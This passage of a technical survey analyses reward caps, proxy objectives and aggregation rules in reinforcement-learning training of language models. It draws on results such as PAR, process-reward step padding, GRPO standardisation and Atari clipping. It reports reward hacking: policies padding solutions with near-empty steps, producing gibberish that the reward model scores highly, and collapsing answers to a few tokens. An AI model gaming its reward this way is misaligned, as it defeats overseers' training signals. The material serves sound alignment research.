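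A hard ceiling on only some components gives much less protection. If one component is still uncapped, the proof's central step still works, because the robot can take resources from an omitted attribute, or from the surplus above a cap, and spend them on the uncapped component.

### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the robot can do this, and the proxy correctly measures the utility of the included attributes given those starting values, any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

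The designer can also update the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees no benefit, because in the worst case the robot destroys much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the designer's safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately. The guarantee is much better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only in order to increase the included ones.

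With an efficient robot, the designer should build the proxy from the $J$ attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy increases utility. The designer has to choose a new proxy before the robot moves too far, so the robot must not change the world faster than the designer can respond. These updates keep increasing utility until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes have equal sensitivity.

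The two remedies work best together. If the robot holds the omitted attributes fixed, and the designer includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes at each update, the process reaches the best possible state. (All of these remedies assume that utility has no increasing returns and that resource costs don't fall as attributes grow, along with some smoothness conditions.)

A reward cap acts like part of an update. In the worked example, the cap of 6 stops rewarding detail exactly when more detail becomes harmful. But an update would also replace confident wording with something more valuable, whereas the cap leaves confident wording as the only way to increase the reward.

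### Objectives that include everything but trade it off wrongly

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) criticises the model for considering only proxies that omit some attributes. A proxy could also respond to everything people value and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and finds that it can also lead to bad outcomes.

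Suppose human value is $2a + b$, the agent's value is $a + 2b$, and resources limit $a + b$ to 10. The best outcome for people is $a = 10$, which is worth 20 to them. The agent instead chooses $b = 10$, which is worth only 10 to people, even though its objective rewards both attributes.

Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which increasing one attribute would require reducing another. When the range of possible states is bounded, every point on this frontier is the best outcome for some proxy that increases with all the right attributes. So if human value at some point on the frontier is $\eta$ or lower, fully optimising some proxy of this kind pushes human value to $\eta$ or lower. In their example, a restaurant agent has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction. Some proxies that reward both would lead it to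 serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction.

The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Optimising such a proxy still leads to the Pareto frontier, so it doesn't waste resources, and how much people lose depends on the frontier's shape. It can lead to the worst possible state only if the range of possible states has a fairly unusual shape.

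Caps are meant to change how components trade off. Below the cap in the worked example, the policy will give up one unit of confident wording for anything more than half a unit of detail. Above the cap, it will give up any amount of surplus detail for a little more confident wording. This is the right trade-off if surplus detail has no value. If people value it, the cap introduces an error of the kind that Cross and colleagues study, although their theorem covers only strictly increasing proxies and so doesn't formally apply to a hard ceiling.

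In another of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and the four possible outcomes are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, if the trains crash, 0. If the agent's values are correct except that it assigns 1 to the crash, it will cause the crash. Capping its whole reward at 0.9 would make the crash tie with the best outcome, so the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer the crash, but it would have no reason to avoid it either.

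### How often a capped reward is unhackable

The cleaning robot in Skalse and colleagues can also illustrate a cap. Suppose that cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and that the designer caps the reward for each room at 1. A plan that cleans more rooms always earns a higher capped reward. It is also truly better, since even the two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than the kitchen alone. The capped reward gives some plans of different value the same score, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, so the true and capped rewards are an unhackable pair.

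This stops being true if the kitchen is worth 3. The capped reward is then 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

So far the robot has had to choose a fixed set of rooms. If it can also choose at random, the cap is unsafe even with the kitchen's true value back at 2. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom half the time. The expected capped reward is 1.5 and the expected true value is 1.75. If it cleans only the kitchen, the capped reward is 1 and the true value is 2, so the policy with the higher capped reward has the lower true value.

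This is a simple case of the earlier theorem about how rarely a pair of reward functions is unhackable when every policy is available. The theorem holds because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so small changes to a policy can usually raise one expected reward while lowering another. Applied to a true reward and a capped version of it, the theorem implies that any cap on the reward for individual actions that changes the ranking of policies at all, even by creating a tie, must also reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, unless it makes all policies equal.

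The result depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove it for any set that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it contains some policy and every small variation on that policy. Examples are the set of all policies with close to the maximum proxy reward and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. So a designer can't avoid the problem by considering only well-trained policies. But if the set is finite and at least two of its policies behave differently, then for every reward function there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it, ranks the policies differently and doesn't rate them all equal.

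Language models sample their outputs at random and training changes their probabilities gradually, so they look more like the first case. But a network of fixed size may not be able to produce every small variation on its behaviour, and the theorem also assumes a finite environment. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that any cap is safe for all policies, but it is less useful for predicting the result of a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

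### How group standardisation strengthens displacement

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo much of a soft cap, and it can also give a very small free component a large effect. Suppose four answers to a prompt all score 1 for correctness, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for confident wording. The rewards are 1, 1, 1.01 and 1.01. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. A bonus worth one hundredth as much as correctness therefore determines the whole update.

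(These figures divide by the number of answers when calculating the standard deviation. The earlier examples divided by one less, which would give ±0.87 here.)

Now suppose the correctness scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the bonuses are 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.01. The rewards are 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, and the advantages are about −1.01, −0.99, +0.99 and +1.01. The bonus changes an answer's advantage by only about 0.02, a hundredth of its effect when every answer has the same correctness score.

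Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often a group of $G$ answers is either all correct or all wrong. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the probability is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Based on measured success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. This analysis covers only rewards of 0 or 1, but if a bonus is added, any unanimous group in which the bonus varies will produce a full-sized update based only on the bonus, instead of no update.

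A cap makes it more common for all the answers in a group to get the same score. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10. Without a cap, a bonus of 0.01 would change an answer's advantage in GRPO by only about 0.01. With quality capped at 6, all four answers tie, and if two of them earn the bonus, their advantages are 2 higher than those of the other two. Optimisation can therefore shift suddenly to the uncapped component, even when that component has a tiny weight.

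Standardising the reward also weakens the protection from a KL penalty. In the form of GRPO that Kassenaar and colleagues give, the algorithm standardises the reward first and subtracts the KL penalty separately. When standardisation turns a reward difference of 0.01 into a difference of 2, the penalty stays the same size, so it has to counteract an incentive 200 times as strong.

### Removing the standard deviation

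A designer could change this in two simple ways. One is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Dr. GRPO*, a variant of GRPO, does. The other is to discard groups in which all the *correctness* scores are equal. *DAPO*, another variant, discards groups in which the standard deviation of the rewards is zero, but that wouldn't help here because the bonus makes the standard deviation positive. The table shows how much the bonus of 0.01 changes an answer's advantage in each case.

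| Method | All four answers correct | Two of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2 | 0.02 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Discard groups with equal correctness, then divide | No update | 0.02 |

Subtracting only the mean keeps the bonus in proportion but doesn't remove it. If correctness is saturated on most prompts, many small updates in the same direction can still add up. Discarding the groups with equal correctness removes these updates, but it also removes useful ones, because a designer who wants a model to learn which of several correct answers is shortest needs those groups.

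Kassenaar and colleagues encountered this problem with a discount that slightly reduced the reward for longer answers. When every answer in a group was correct, the small differences in length became full-sized advantages, which diverted training from harder problems. They therefore used only mean subtraction. The average response length fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811 in their final model, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems went from 0.796 before training to 0.782. Other parts of their method, including limits on response length, also affected these results.

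*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in recommendation, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If one list in a group contains an item that one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain no named items, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. In one run, the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained without trouble once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, so they describe this as a worst case. They calculate that for rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of eight, the scaling of the advantage varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Threshold rewards therefore avoid most of the problem when they are the only reward, but adding a small bonus brings it back.

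The effect of dropping the division seems to depend on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy and close together, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and reliable. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares four changes to GRPO, including this one, on grade-school maths with a model of about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, the four modified versions had average accuracies between 0.497 and 0.537, compared with 0.526 for a standard run.

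With several rewards, dropping the division can also leave a component unlearned. The division magnifies harmful bonuses, but it can also help the model start learning a useful component. Liu and colleagues dropped the division when training a model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76.33% under standard GRPO. Its average accuracy was also slightly lower, at 29.26% compared with 30.18%.

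### Components that saturate at different times

Rewards can also saturate without a cap, when a model has learned most of what it can from a component. He et al. observed this in a tool-calling task with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off after about 25 to 30 training steps. The format reward stayed near zero until correctness had largely levelled off, then began to rise quickly.

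They also measured each reward's *coefficient of variation*, its standard deviation divided by its mean, which shows how much the scores in a batch still differ. The coefficient for correctness fell almost to zero early in training, while the one for format stayed much higher for most of the run.

The displacement argument predicts this order of events, but the curves can't show that format rose because correctness levelled off. The model might have needed longer to learn the format. The shift was also desirable, since the designers wanted correct formatting. Not all rewards follow this pattern. In the Reddit task, both quality and conciseness improved throughout training.

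A component that has nearly saturated can still interfere with the others. Suppose four answers score 0.97, 1.03, 1 and 1 on correctness, where the small differences are noise, and the first answer also earns 0.04 for a format the model is beginning to learn. The totals are 1.01, 1.03, 1 and 1. The first answer gets an advantage of zero, while the second gets +1.63 because of the noise. He et al. use a similar example to explain why fixed weights can slow learning.

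The proposed solution, SAW, weights each component in proportion to its coefficient of variation, so components whose scores still vary count for more. This made the format reward plateau earlier. Accuracy gains on a separate tool-calling benchmark were small. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 32.55% to 33.53% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 36.27% to 36.35% for one with 3 billion. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

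A hard cap can have the same effect more abruptly. If the designer caps correctness at 0.95 in the four-answer example, the noise disappears, the first answer's advantage rises to +1.73, and the other three get −0.58, so the whole update favours the answer with the better format. If the 0.04 had rewarded confident wording instead of good format, the update would have favoured that just as strongly.

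## What happened when experimenters capped a reward

The strongest evidence for caps comes from language models trained on a single learned score. Fu and colleagues began with Gemma2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, and UltraFeedback, a dataset that pairs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. They trained the language model to imitate the preferred answers. They also trained a reward model to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, and it was correct on about 70% of test pairs. They then used PPO to train the language model on the reward model's scores, in one pass through about 33,000 prompts. To check whether the answers had improved, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with answers from before PPO.

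Without a cap, the reward kept rising while the policy won fewer and fewer of these comparisons. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy replied with a meaningless string of technical terms that included "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks".

A fixed ceiling reduced the problem. Lowering the ceiling reduced raw scores but increased wins, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues show these runs, including the one with a ceiling of 5, only as training curves. Their main comparison has no scores for fixed ceilings, but it does include the sigmoid reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR), and several other ways of changing the reward.

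The table shows results after one pass of training. The win rate is measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts, and corrected for the advantage that longer answers tend to have. The starting model scores 50% by definition. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00 | 4.56 | 1.0 |
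| Raw score | 0.10 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Rescaled by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3.5 |
| Clipped one standard deviation either side of running mean | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 4.82 | 1.7 |
| Min-max rescaling | 66.98 | 4.88 | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 5.06 | 1.3 |

PAR, which bounds the reward, had the best scores, but an uncapped method also helped. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.67%.

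### Why one bounded reward failed

The running clip did no better than the raw score, even though it has a ceiling and a floor. This may be partly because its ceiling rises with the policy's average score. Moving limits can't be the whole explanation, though, because min-max rescaling also has them and did almost as well as PAR.

The size of the remaining incentive may matter more. Suppose raw scores have ranged from −10 to 10 during training, and the current mean is 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Raising an answer's score from 4 to 5 adds 1 to the reward under the running clip. It adds only 0.05 under min-max rescaling, which divides by the full range of 20, and 0.011 under PAR with a reference answer that scores zero.

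The KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.005 in this comparison, offsets these gains. A gain of 0.011 is enough to cancel the penalty for making an answer about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A gain of 0.05 is enough for a factor of about 22,000, and a gain of 1 for a factor of $e^{200}$, at which point the penalty is effectively no restriction. So min-max rescaling may have worked largely because it made the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

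The ranges in this calculation are invented, and Fu and colleagues did not test the explanation separately. Two of their results fit it, though. Rescaling by the mean and standard deviation keeps typical rewards near zero however far the raw scores rise, but it doesn't shrink the incentive as the overall range grows, and it failed too. And when training continued for a second pass, the win rate under min-max rescaling declined while PAR's stayed high, as one would expect if min-max leaves a weak incentive in place. (The averaged reward model also declined in the second pass, so a late decline doesn't always have this cause.)

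The effect of a cap also depends on where the reward rises fastest. PAR's reward is an estimated probability of preference, and DeepSeek-V3's judgments roughly matched this estimate up to about 0.8. Above that, the estimate was unreliable. Fu and colleagues tried another sigmoid that also stays between 0 and 1 but is steepest three points above the reference, where PAR's estimate is already 0.95 and therefore in the unreliable range. The policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward.

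PAR doesn't remove the incentive in this region either. An answer reaches an estimate of 0.8 when it scores about 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.16, compared with 0.25 when the two scores are equal, and most of its decline toward zero comes at higher scores.

### Caps and the critic

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success mainly to its effect on the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict reward. The critic learns by minimising its squared error, so very large rewards produce large errors and make its predictions unstable. Bad predictions lead to bad advantage estimates, which cause large policy updates in the wrong direction. The critic's error was indeed much steadier under PAR than with the raw score.

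They also prove that if every per-token reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is one million, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a stable critic. The actual reward is less of a problem than the theorem's worst case, because PAR gives it only once, at the end of the answer, and a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

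If the critic is the main problem, PAR should help less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues with human preferences, using four language models and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. With PPO, two models collapsed when trained on the raw score. In one of them, Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. A third model, Gemma2-2B, declined gradually without PAR. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved with or without it.

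With GRPO, the differences were smaller. Gemma2-2B was stable under both rewards. Qwen3-4B-Base finished with a win rate of about 0.84 on the raw score and 0.81 with PAR. Llama3.1-8B showed reward hacking, and its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 when trained on the raw score. PAR reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and that run ended at about 0.62.

This pattern supports the critic explanation, but it also fits the KL-penalty explanation. In these experiments, PPO calculates advantages from a reward that includes the penalty, so shrinking the rest of the reward makes the penalty relatively stronger. GRPO keeps the penalty outside the standardised reward, so shrinking the reward has almost no effect on the balance between the two. The Llama result also shows that reward hacking can happen without a critic.

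PAR mainly made it easier to decide when to stop training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to improve the best win rate reached during a run. With the raw score, a designer has to stop before the win rate declines, whereas with PAR it stays high after the reward levels off. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, well above either GRPO run.

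Most of these results depend on judgments by language models. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons themselves and preferred the PAR-trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The check covered only one model trained with PAR, so it is weaker evidence about the comparison with other methods.

### Paying for each step of reasoning

An earlier experiment combined a capped reward with an uncapped one. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on maths problems with PPO. One reward was for a correct final answer. The other came from a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to be correct. The step scores were meant to help the policy learn from partly correct solutions.

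Instead, the policy learned to add steps. On one problem about a number sequence, it wrote five reasonable steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with steps that contained a single word or symbol. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but together they brought the total to about 146. A correct answer earned 5 points in the main experiments, so 42 such steps at 0.12 each would have added more reward than solving the problem.

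A simple cap on the score for each step would not have fixed this, because extra steps would still have earned something. Gao and colleagues therefore combined a cap with a subtraction. If $r_k$ is the score for step $k$ and $\eta$ is a chosen threshold, their Clip rule pays

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

Each step's reward is now zero or negative, so adding steps to a solution can never increase the total. With a threshold of 0.5, an empty step that scores 0.12 lowers the total by 0.38, while a step that scores 0.9 leaves it unchanged. The policy can still repeat high-scoring steps without losing reward, but it no longer gains any by doing so.

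The Clip rule also creates a small opposite incentive to leave out useful but uncertain steps. A step that scores 0.3 subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and the policy can avoid that penalty by omitting the step. Only the reward for a correct answer discourages this.

Their other remedy, Delta, makes most of the step scores cancel. For a solution with $K$ steps, step $k$ earns

$$\begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

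The last step earns nothing because the check on the final answer already covers it. When the rewards are added together, each score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

Five steps with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93 earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, for a total of 0.98. Adding a hundred empty steps at the end would not change the total. The scores cancel in the same way from any later step, so the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to $r_k$, and each step still gets credit for its own score.

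Delta resembles potential-based shaping, except that the reward left after summing over the steps depends on the first step, which the policy generates. Delta can therefore still change which policy is best, although the process reward can add at most 1 point to a solution.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. All the trained models also received the reward for correct answers.

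| Additional reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Rescaled step scores, after two epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Rescaled step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta prevented a collapse that rescaling only delayed. But the fairest comparison is with training on the correctness reward alone, and over that baseline the two rules together added only 0.86 percentage points with greedy decoding and 1.15 with sampling. They also improved sampling accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points for all five of the other models that Gao and colleagues tested, though for one of those models greedy accuracy was slightly lower than with the correctness reward alone.

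Displacement helped the designers in this experiment. Once extra steps stopped earning reward, the main way left to gain it was to answer correctly, which a program could check reliably. Capping the step scores would have been riskier if the other component had rewarded confident wording.

### Finding the right limit for each component

A designer who caps several components of a reward has to decide where to set each limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to measure where the limits should be for a reward with two components. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component, METEOR, measured how closely the line's words matched those in a human reply. The other checked whether the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question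 or giving information. They used an average of several other automatic measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for the true objective.

The experimenters first trained the model on each component separately, with no KL penalty. In both cases, the measure of true quality rose and then fell as the component's score increased. They call the component score at which quality peaked the *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores, and predicted quality was highest at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points.

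The limits depend on each other because training on one component can change the other. Suppose quality is highest when the two scores add up to 10. If the intent score stays at 2 while the model trains on METEOR, the best METEOR score appears to be 8. A similar run for intent might also give 8. Using both limits together would allow a total of 16, well above the best total of 10. In the real experiment, the limits from the joint surface gave better results than those from the separate runs.

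Moskovitz and colleagues' best method trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while making the average score for each of the two rewards *equal* to its limit. During training, the algorithm raised a reward's weight when its average score was too low and lowered the weight when the average was too high. The weight could become negative, so going past the limit reduced the reward, which a reward cap never does.

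A second version required each average score only to be *at least* its limit. Once a component passed its limit, its weight could fall to zero but not below. This version did nearly as well, but the intent score kept rising past its limit, which may be why the final quality was slightly lower. Moskovitz and colleagues had warned of this risk, since training on other components can keep pushing up a component that is no longer rewarded. A cap on one component can therefore fail to limit the behaviour it targets if that behaviour also raises other scores.

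The version most like a cap maximised a weighted sum of the two components while keeping each component's average at or below its limit. It stayed within the limits but did worse than the other two versions. Moskovitz and colleagues believe it did worse because training became unstable, as the objective rewarded raising the same scores that the constraints held down.

Setting the limits 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Setting them 10% higher also made quality worse, because training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Finding the right limits required repeated measurements of the true objective. A search method that adjusted the limits during a single run reduced the amount of training but still needed those measurements. The experiment used a small model and only two reward components, so it is weak evidence about how hard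 it would be to find the limits for a reward with many components.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists limits on the reward among the standard remedies, along with stronger KL penalties and stopping training early. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the constrained method as a baseline, but with a single reward model, so no second component could interact with the first. A direct test of displacement would change the cap on one component, leave another uncapped, and measure both along with the true objective. Fu and colleagues had only one reward, Gao and colleagues had an uncapped component that was close to the true objective, and Moskovitz and colleagues changed both limits together.

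### Clipped rewards in Atari games

It is easier to see how a cap changes behaviour in video games, because the true score is available. In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a system that learned to play dozens of Atari games with the same settings. Scores differ enormously between games, so DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This made training easier, but any event worth at least one point then earned the same reward.

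In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, while eating a pellet earns far fewer. After clipping, each earns 1. If chasing a ghost takes as long as eating five pellets, the system earns five times as much from the pellets. Because the cap applies to each event and not to the total, the system learns to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) replaced the clipping with a method called Pop-Art. Pop-Art continually rescales the values the network learns to predict, while adjusting the network so that its existing predictions don't change. This keeps the updates to a manageable size without giving a ghost and a pellet the same reward. The paper compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 games, using an improved version of DQN called Double DQN. The table shows the scores for six of the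 games.

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,412 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

Clipping also changed the style of play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the system trained with clipping treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the one trained with Pop-Art hunted ghosts. The cap moved optimisation from rare, high-value events to common, low-value ones, which is displacement within a single reward.

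In Time Pilot, the same shift was useful. The Pop-Art system quickly shot a valuable mothership, which moved it to the next level. The clipped system ignored the mothership, shot at everything else that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest this happened partly because both systems discounted later rewards so heavily that only those in about the next dozen seconds mattered. The uncapped reward was therefore also an imperfect proxy for the final score, and the cap happened to correct some of the error.

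Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalised scores was 0.4%, while the mean difference was 34%, because scores improved enormously in a few games. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, however, because Pop-Art also changed how the network learned. Removing the clipping alone was hardly practical, because the typical size of an update then varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate suited them all.

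*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) is a better comparison because it tested Pop-Art both with and without clipping. A single system using Pop-Art learned all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipping and 101% without. A baseline without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipping and almost zero without. The baseline therefore needed clipping to control the scale of the rewards, while clipping made much less difference once Pop-Art did this.

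The choice of games probably explains much of this result. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping raised the mean score more than the alternatives it tested, and it points out that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many Atari games. Clipping could do badly in a task where one rare event matters most. Many later Atari systems instead used a function that compresses large values without making them equal. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards. With this function, a ghost still counts for more than a pellet, but the difference no longer overwhelms the updates.

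## Weighted sums, tiers and gates

A cap limits how much reward one component can contribute, but the rule that combines the components determines what the policy gives up to get that reward. Under the most common rule, the weighted sum, a gain in any component can offset a loss in any other. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 point and an answer under 200 tokens adds 0.3. Working through a hard maths problem takes more than 200 tokens and succeeds with probability $p$, so it scores $p$ points on average. A short guess is almost never right, but it always gets the 0.3 points for length. Reasoning therefore has a higher expected reward than guessing only on problems that the policy solves more than 30% of the time.

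A smaller weight lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.05, guessing is still better on problems that the policy solves less than 5% of the time, and a training set may well contain some of those. Both components in this example are already capped, since each gives at most a fixed amount. Guessing is better on these problems because it gets its reward reliably, and capping the size of the reward doesn't change that.

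### Tiers and thresholds

A tiered reward increases in steps. Suppose code that compiles gets a reward of 0.3 and code that also passes its tests gets 1. The policy can write a trivial program that always compiles and never passes, or it can attempt a real solution. If a failed attempt gets 0, the attempt has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time.

Failed attempts often compile, though. If a share $q$ of them do, an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns on average

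$$p + 0.3\,q\,(1-p),$$

which is more than 0.3 when

$$p > \frac{0.3\,(1-q)}{1-0.3\,q}.$$

| Share of failed attempts that compile | Success rate needed to beat the trivial program |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% |
| 100% | anything above zero |

A low tier does the most harm when trying for the next tier risks losing the reward for the low one. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a low tier that serious attempts nearly always reach, although such a tier gives the policy less guidance.

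Under GRPO, lowering the reward for compiling may not weaken its effect. Suppose none of four sampled programs passes, but three compile and earn 0.3 each, while the fourth fails to compile and earns 0. The advantages are +0.5 for each program that compiles and −1.5 for the one that doesn't, and they would be the same if compiling earned 0.01. The update reinforces whatever the three programs have in common, which might be a serious approach to the problem or just triviality.

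A reward that an empty program could earn doesn't always lead to empty programs. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on coding problems, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short responses that passed all of them. They then added a reward for code that ran without errors, which an empty program would earn. Under GRPO, buggy programs became rarer on all four test sets, falling from 14.1% to 3.9% on one of them, and the share of tests passed rose on three. Under GDPO, their own training method, buggy programs also became rarer, but the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points on every set. The model had passed between 28% and 47% of the tests before training, so a real attempt already had a reasonable chance of earning reward.

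A policy tends to settle just inside a threshold if something else in the objective favours getting close to it. For example, if longer reasoning makes answers more accurate and the limit is 200 tokens, the best answers use nearly all 200. A policy that can't control its length exactly does better to leave a margin. If its answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, aiming for 160 keeps about 98% of answers within the limit. But if nothing else depends on length, the policy can end up anywhere below the limit.

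Li and colleagues saw both patterns. When they rewarded two Llama models for answers under 128 tokens, the models learned to reason within the limit in several runs and answered 55% to 62% of problems correctly, compared with 77% when only correctness earned reward. In other Llama runs, and in most runs with Qwen models and a 200-token limit, the answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens.

### Orderings, minimums and gates

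Other ways of combining components are meant to prevent a high score on an easy component from making up for a low score on a hard one. A *lexicographic ordering* compares outputs on the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. If correctness comes first and brevity second, every correct output ranks above every wrong one, and brevity decides the order within each group. If the first component is a fine-grained score, exact ties are rare and the second component has almost no influence. A cap on the first component restores that influence, because all outputs that reach the cap tie.

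For two pass/fail components, any weighted sum that gives correctness the larger weight ranks individual answers in the same order as a lexicographic comparison, but it can rank policies differently. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, a policy that writes long answers and gets 5% of them right earns 0.045 on average, while one that writes short wrong answers earns 0.1. A lexicographic comparison of the averages would prefer the first policy, because 5% correct is more than zero.

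The *minimum rule* sets the reward to the lowest of the component scores. An answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity gets a reward of 0.4, and greater accuracy adds nothing until clarity reaches 0.9. In effect, every component except the lowest is saturated. The rule therefore works only if the components have comparable scales. With pass/fail components, the reward is 1 if the answer passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

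A gate pays one component only if another reaches a threshold. The rule that Liu and colleagues use is equivalent to multiplying component $r_k$ by a switch:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t].$$

Here $r_l$ is the component that opens the gate and $t$ is the threshold. The switch $\mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$ equals 1 when $r_l$ reaches $t$ and 0 otherwise. The table compares four rules for an answer that can be correct, short, both or neither. Li and colleagues tested this version of the gate, in which a correct answer earns half a point, plus another half point if it is also short.

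| Answer | Equal sum | 0.9/0.1 sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate gives a short wrong answer no more reward than a long wrong one, so GRPO's standardisation cannot magnify any extra reward for short wrong answers.

### Why the easier component wins

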